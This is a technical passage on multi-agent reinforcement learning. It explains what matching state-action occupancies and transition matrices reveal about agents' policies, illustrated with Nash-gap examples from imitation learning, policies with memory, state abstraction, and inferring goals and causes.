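Sampling error can make these paths look longer than they are. Estimated distances are rarely zero, so a policy that has stopped changing still appears to move a little at every update. Nkhumise and colleagues' bound on the error of the path length grows in proportion to the number of updates. Sampling error may therefore explain part of the high ESL values on the grid with random moves, especially for SAC, which needed about 2,500 updates there. An analyst can check for this error by measuring the distance between repeated recordings of the same policy, or by comparing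 policies at wider intervals.

Both indices assume that the final policy is optimal. For runs that failed to find an optimal policy, Nkhumise and colleagues measured the direct distance to the last policy instead. On the grid with random moves, this version of ESL gave the four algorithms the same ranking as ESL on the successful runs. But by itself it can't distinguish good learning from bad, because a run that goes straight to a poor policy would score a perfect 1. The researchers expect it to be useful only when the last policy is closer to the optimal one than the first policy was.

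The assumption is harder to satisfy with several learning agents, because the best policy for each depends on the others, and training may never converge. The path is still useful as a description if the analyst treats the last policy as a reference point instead of an optimum. An agent's occupancy can also change when only its partner has learned. Pairing each saved version of the agent with the same frozen partner would show how much of the change comes from the agent's own learning.

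## What matching summaries do not establish

Two different joint policies can have the same occupancy and the same transition matrix, so that every distance between their summaries is zero. Most of the precise results on this come from imitation learning, in which an algorithm learns a policy from recordings of an expert instead of from rewards. Many imitation methods try to reproduce the expert's occupancy, so researchers have worked out what a perfect match guarantees.

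### Different actions can produce the same visits

As the cyber defender's ineffective "Remove" actions showed, agents can choose different actions and still produce almost the same visits, but their rewards can differ greatly. *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) describes a three-state game in which two agents receive the same rewards and each chooses between two actions. The expert agents always choose the first action and receive an average reward of 2/3 per step. If agent 2 always chooses the second action instead, the average falls to −1, the worst possible. Both joint policies spend a third of the time in each state. The state occupancies therefore cover every state but don't show that agent 2 could gain 5/3 per step by switching back to the first action.

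### Recovering a policy from state-action occupancy

Recording actions as well as states solves this problem for memoryless policies, which depend only on the current state. Let $\rho(s,a)$ be the share of time in which the state is $s$ and the agents choose the joint action $a$. For a memoryless joint policy,

$$\rho(s,a) = d(s)\,\pi(a \mid s).$$

Adding up $\rho(s,a)$ over all joint actions gives $d(s)$. If $d(s)$ is above zero, dividing by it gives the policy:

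$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\rho(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\rho(s,a')}.$$

Two memoryless joint policies with the same state-action occupancy therefore choose every joint action with the same probability in every state they visit.

Suppose two agents spend 20% of their time facing each other at a crossing. During 10% of their total time, A goes and B waits, and during the other 10%, B goes and A waits. Dividing 0.1 by 0.2 gives each joint action a probability of 0.5 at the crossing. The analyst has to record the joint actions to see this, because separate records would show only that each agent goes half the time when at the crossing.

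The formula divides zero by zero in an unvisited state, so any policy there fits the data equally well. If play visits every state, a policy that matches an expert's state-action occupancy must be the expert's policy. Qin and Etesami's learning algorithm obtains policies by this kind of division and avoids zero denominators by keeping the occupancy of every state-action pair above a small minimum. Greedy agents have no such minimum, so an analyst who records them can still encounter zero denominators.

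### Matched play that another agent can exploit

What an agent would do in unvisited states matters if another agent can lead play there. Bergerault and colleagues measure this with the Nash gap, the most that any one agent could gain by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs:

$$\text{Nash gap}(\pi) = \max_i \max_{\pi_i'}\left[V_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - V_i(\pi)\right].$$

Here $V_i$ is agent $i$'s expected return, and $\pi_{-i}$ is the other agents' policies. The gap is zero exactly when the joint policy is a Nash equilibrium.

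Their theorem concerns Markov games with discounted rewards and no time limit. It assumes that the agents choose their actions independently with memoryless policies, that the expert's joint policy is a Nash equilibrium, and that the learned policy has exactly the expert's state-action occupancy, as it might with unlimited data. Even then, in some games the learned policy's Nash gap grows in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)$, as fast as the highest possible return.

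Bergerault and colleagues adapted the result from one that Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024) proved for fixed-length episodes in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*. In a simple version of their game, two agents receive the same rewards over 100 steps, and each can take action 1, 2 or 3.

- At the start, agent 1 controls where they go. Action 2 leads to a junction, and its other actions lead to the lower road.
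- At the junction, they reach the upper road only if agent 1 chooses action 2 and agent 2 chooses action 1. Otherwise they join the lower road.
- The upper road pays 1 per step until the episode ends. Everything else pays nothing.

The expert agents both choose action 1 at the start and would both choose action 3 at the junction. The learned policy is the same except that both agents would choose action 1 at the junction.

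| Joint policy | Agent 2's action at the junction | Return if both follow the policy | Return if agent 1 switches to action 2 at the start and the junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Learned | 1 | 0 | 98 |

The agents never reach the junction under either the expert policy or the learned policy, so the two policies have identical occupancies and transition matrices. The expert policy is an equilibrium because neither agent can reach the upper road by changing only its own actions. Under the learned policy, agent 1 can reach that road by the third step, so the Nash gap is 98.

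In Bergerault and colleagues' discounted version, the junction also gives a reward of 1. This would give agent 1 a reason to deviate from the expert policy too, so the expert would not be at an equilibrium. If the junction gives no reward, as in the original, the argument holds and the gap is $\gamma^2/(1-\gamma)$, which is also about 98 when $\gamma = 0.99$.

Tang and colleagues explain the problem by splitting the deviating agent's gain into three parts:

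$$\underbrace{V(\text{learned, deviation}) - V(\text{expert, deviation})}_{\text{how the others react}} + \underbrace{V(\text{expert, deviation}) - V(\text{expert})}_{\text{gain against the expert}} + \underbrace{V(\text{expert}) - V(\text{learned})}_{\text{ordinary difference in return}}.$$

Matching the occupancy makes the last part zero, and the second part can't be positive if the expert is at an equilibrium. The first part depends on what the other agents do in the states the deviation leads to, and it accounts for all 98 points in the example. With only one agent, the first part disappears because there is no other agent to react.

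A large Nash gap does not always mean that somebody would suffer, since agent 1's deviation in this example would benefit both agents. The danger is clearer when one agent's gain is the other's loss. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) shows that imitation from recordings alone can fail in such games if the data don't cover the states that a deviating agent can reach. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger result using a game with three states. At the start, agent 2 chooses between a safe state, where nothing is at stake, and a contest that favours agent 1. At an equilibrium, agent 2 avoids the contest, so the recordings never show how agent 1 would play it.

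Suppose that in the contest each agent shows heads or tails at every step, and agent 1 wins 3 from agent 2 if they match and loses 1 if they don't. If agent 1 flips a coin, it gains an average of 1 per step whatever agent 2 does. A learned policy that always shows heads has the same occupancy as the expert, because neither ever enters the contest. But against the learned policy, agent 2 can enter the contest, show tails every time and win 1 per step.

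The number of recordings needed grows at least in proportion to how much more often a deviating agent could reach a state than the recorded agents do. If the recorded agents enter the contest in one episode in 1,000 and a deviating agent could enter it in every episode, this ratio is 1,000. If the recorded agents never enter the contest, no number of recordings is enough.

The alternative is to query the expert policy for its actions. In Freihaut and colleagues' interactive method, one agent learns to reach each state in turn while its opponent follows the expert policy, and the algorithm then collects the expert's actions there. An analyst who has the frozen policies can adapt this method by training a temporary agent to lead a frozen partner into an unvisited state and recording the partner's actions.

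Matching is also safe if each expert agent's policy is the best choice whatever the others do, because no agent can then gain by steering play to other states. Bergerault and colleagues show that the Nash gap is then at most $2n\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ for $n$ agents. Here $\epsilon$ is the sum over actions of the absolute differences between an agent's action probabilities and its expert's, averaged over the expert's visits, for the agent with the largest average.

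### Policies with memory

The division above recovers a joint policy only if that policy is memoryless. For agents with memory, it produces a memoryless policy with the same state-action occupancy, but that policy may behave quite differently from the agents.

*Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022) proves that for any policy with memory, there is a memoryless policy with the same occupancy. Because its definition of occupancy covers transitions as well as visits, the two policies also have the same transition matrix if the analyst weights transitions in the same way as visits. Laroche and Tachet Des Combes (2023), in *On the Occupancy Measure of Non-Markovian Policies in Continuous MDPs*, note that textbooks have long included the result for countable states and actions. They extend it to continuous states and actions and show that it can fail when the expected number of visits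 is infinite.

Suppose two agents each start in a central room, visit the room on the left or right, return to the centre and repeat. One picks its first direction at random and then alternates, while the other flips a coin before every trip.

| Statistic | Alternating agent | Coin-flipping agent |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run share of time in the centre, left and right rooms | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 |
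| Probability of going left from the centre | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability that the agent is in the left room again two steps after being there | 0 | 0.5 |
| Episodes of two trips that include both rooms | 100% | 50% |
| Episodes of ten trips with five to each side | 100% | 25% |

The first two rows contain all the information in the long-run occupancy and transition matrix. The third row distinguishes the agents by their sequences of three states, as a two-step Chapman-Kolmogorov check would. The last two rows distinguish them by their visit counts within each episode rather than by averages over episodes.

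If the alternating agent always went left first, its discounted occupancy would be uneven because earlier trips count more. With $\gamma = 0.9$, going left would make up $1/(1+0.9^2)$, or 55%, of its discounted choices in the centre, so a memoryless agent with the same discounted occupancy would go left with probability 0.55 every time. To match occupancy over a finite episode, the policy may also need to depend on the step number.

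Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022), in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, use an example like this to argue that agents need memory to explore evenly within a single episode. In their version with three states and nine steps, remembering the last two states was enough for the best possible exploration. In River Swim, which also has three states but makes one hard to reach, no memory shorter than the ten-step episode was enough. An analyst therefore can't assume that sequences of two or three states will reveal every kind of memory.

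The equivalence result covers a single decision maker, but for a team, the matching memoryless policy may require the agents to randomize jointly. Suppose two agents alternate between left and right and always go to the same side as each other. The matching memoryless joint policy sends both left with probability 0.5 and both right with probability 0.5. Agents that randomize independently can't do this, because they would go to different sides half the time. From the joint summaries, an analyst can therefore rule out independent memoryless agents but can't tell whether the agents use memory or an unrecorded shared signal.

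### Abstract states and estimated counts

These results assume that the analyst knows the exact occupancy of every full environment state. If the analyst instead merges states into categories, dividing by the occupancy gives only an average policy for each category. The transition matrix can also give wrong predictions if the merged states are not lumpable.

Merging states can make the data look complete when they aren't. In the game with the two roads, if the analyst uses the step number as the abstract state, every category has a positive occupancy, and the expert and the learned policy match in all of them. But the second category combines the first part of the lower road with the junction, which the recordings never include.

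An analyst can sometimes justifiably infer things about unvisited states from visited ones. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) shows that in linear Markov games, where rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features, the data need to cover the features rather than every state. Covering categories that an analyst chose for readability isn't necessarily enough.

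Estimated counts add further uncertainty, especially about rarely visited states. These states also have little influence on average measures of similarity. In a state with an occupancy of 0.001, a learned policy could choose the wrong action every time and add only 0.001 to the average total variation distance between its actions and the expert's. This is why the bound that Tang and colleagues prove for ordinary imitation is inversely proportional to the expert's lowest state occupancy.

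Even in the favourable case, where each expert policy is best whatever the others do, the bound requires precise estimates. With two agents, $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards of at most 1, it guarantees a Nash gap below 1 only if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.0025, which corresponds to a total variation distance of 0.00125. To estimate an action probability near 0.5 with a standard error of 0.00125, an analyst would need about 160,000 independent visits to the state.

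There is no quick way to convert an occupancy distance into a precise Nash gap either. Bergerault and colleagues prove that finding the smallest Nash gap possible at a given distance from an equilibrium is at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium, even when the whole game is known. Computer scientists believe that no efficient algorithm can compute a Nash equilibrium for all games.

### Goals and causes

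Suppose a robot spends all its time beside a charger. It might earn reward for staying charged, lose reward for moving, or lose reward for being near another robot that never comes near the charger. All three goals could produce the same occupancies and transition matrices, but they lead to different predictions about what the robot would do if someone moved the charger or the other robot after training.

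Researchers in inverse game theory try to infer agents' goals from their behaviour. Tang and colleagues describe the aim as recovering a set of reward functions that would make the observed behaviour rational, rather than a single one. The set always includes some uninformative functions, such as one that gives an agent the same reward whatever happens and so makes every policy optimal. The approach also assumes that agents are good at pursuing their goals, but trained agents may not be. Few of the pricing agents, for example, played a best response to their partners.

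The cause of a pattern is a separate question from the agent's goal. The robot may stay by the charger because of the reward, because it started there and explored too little, or because its training partner blocked the way out. A recording of frozen policies doesn't include the training history needed to distinguish these causes. To find the cause, the analyst has to change one of these conditions, retrain the agents with several seeds, and see whether the pattern disappears.

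### When visited behaviour is enough

Many questions don't depend on unvisited states. If two robots with frozen policies always start from the same places and work only with each other, their joint occupancy is enough to estimate how often they block a corridor, regardless of what either would do at a junction they never reach.

Tang and colleagues make the same point with a navigation app that recommends routes. Suppose a new version of the app matches the old one's state-action occupancy. If every driver follows the recommendations, they are all as well off as before, whatever reward functions describe their preferences. Matching occupancy is insufficient only when drivers can switch to a route that suits them better.

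An approximate match is also useful under these conditions, because the total variation distance between two policies' state-action occupancies bounds the difference in their average rewards. Unlike the bounds on the Nash gap, this bound requires no assumption about equilibrium or about which states the agents visit.

The conditions must hold for as long as the analyst relies on the answer. If one of the two robots gets a software update, it may lead the pair to the junction, and the old recordings contain no information about what its partner will do there.
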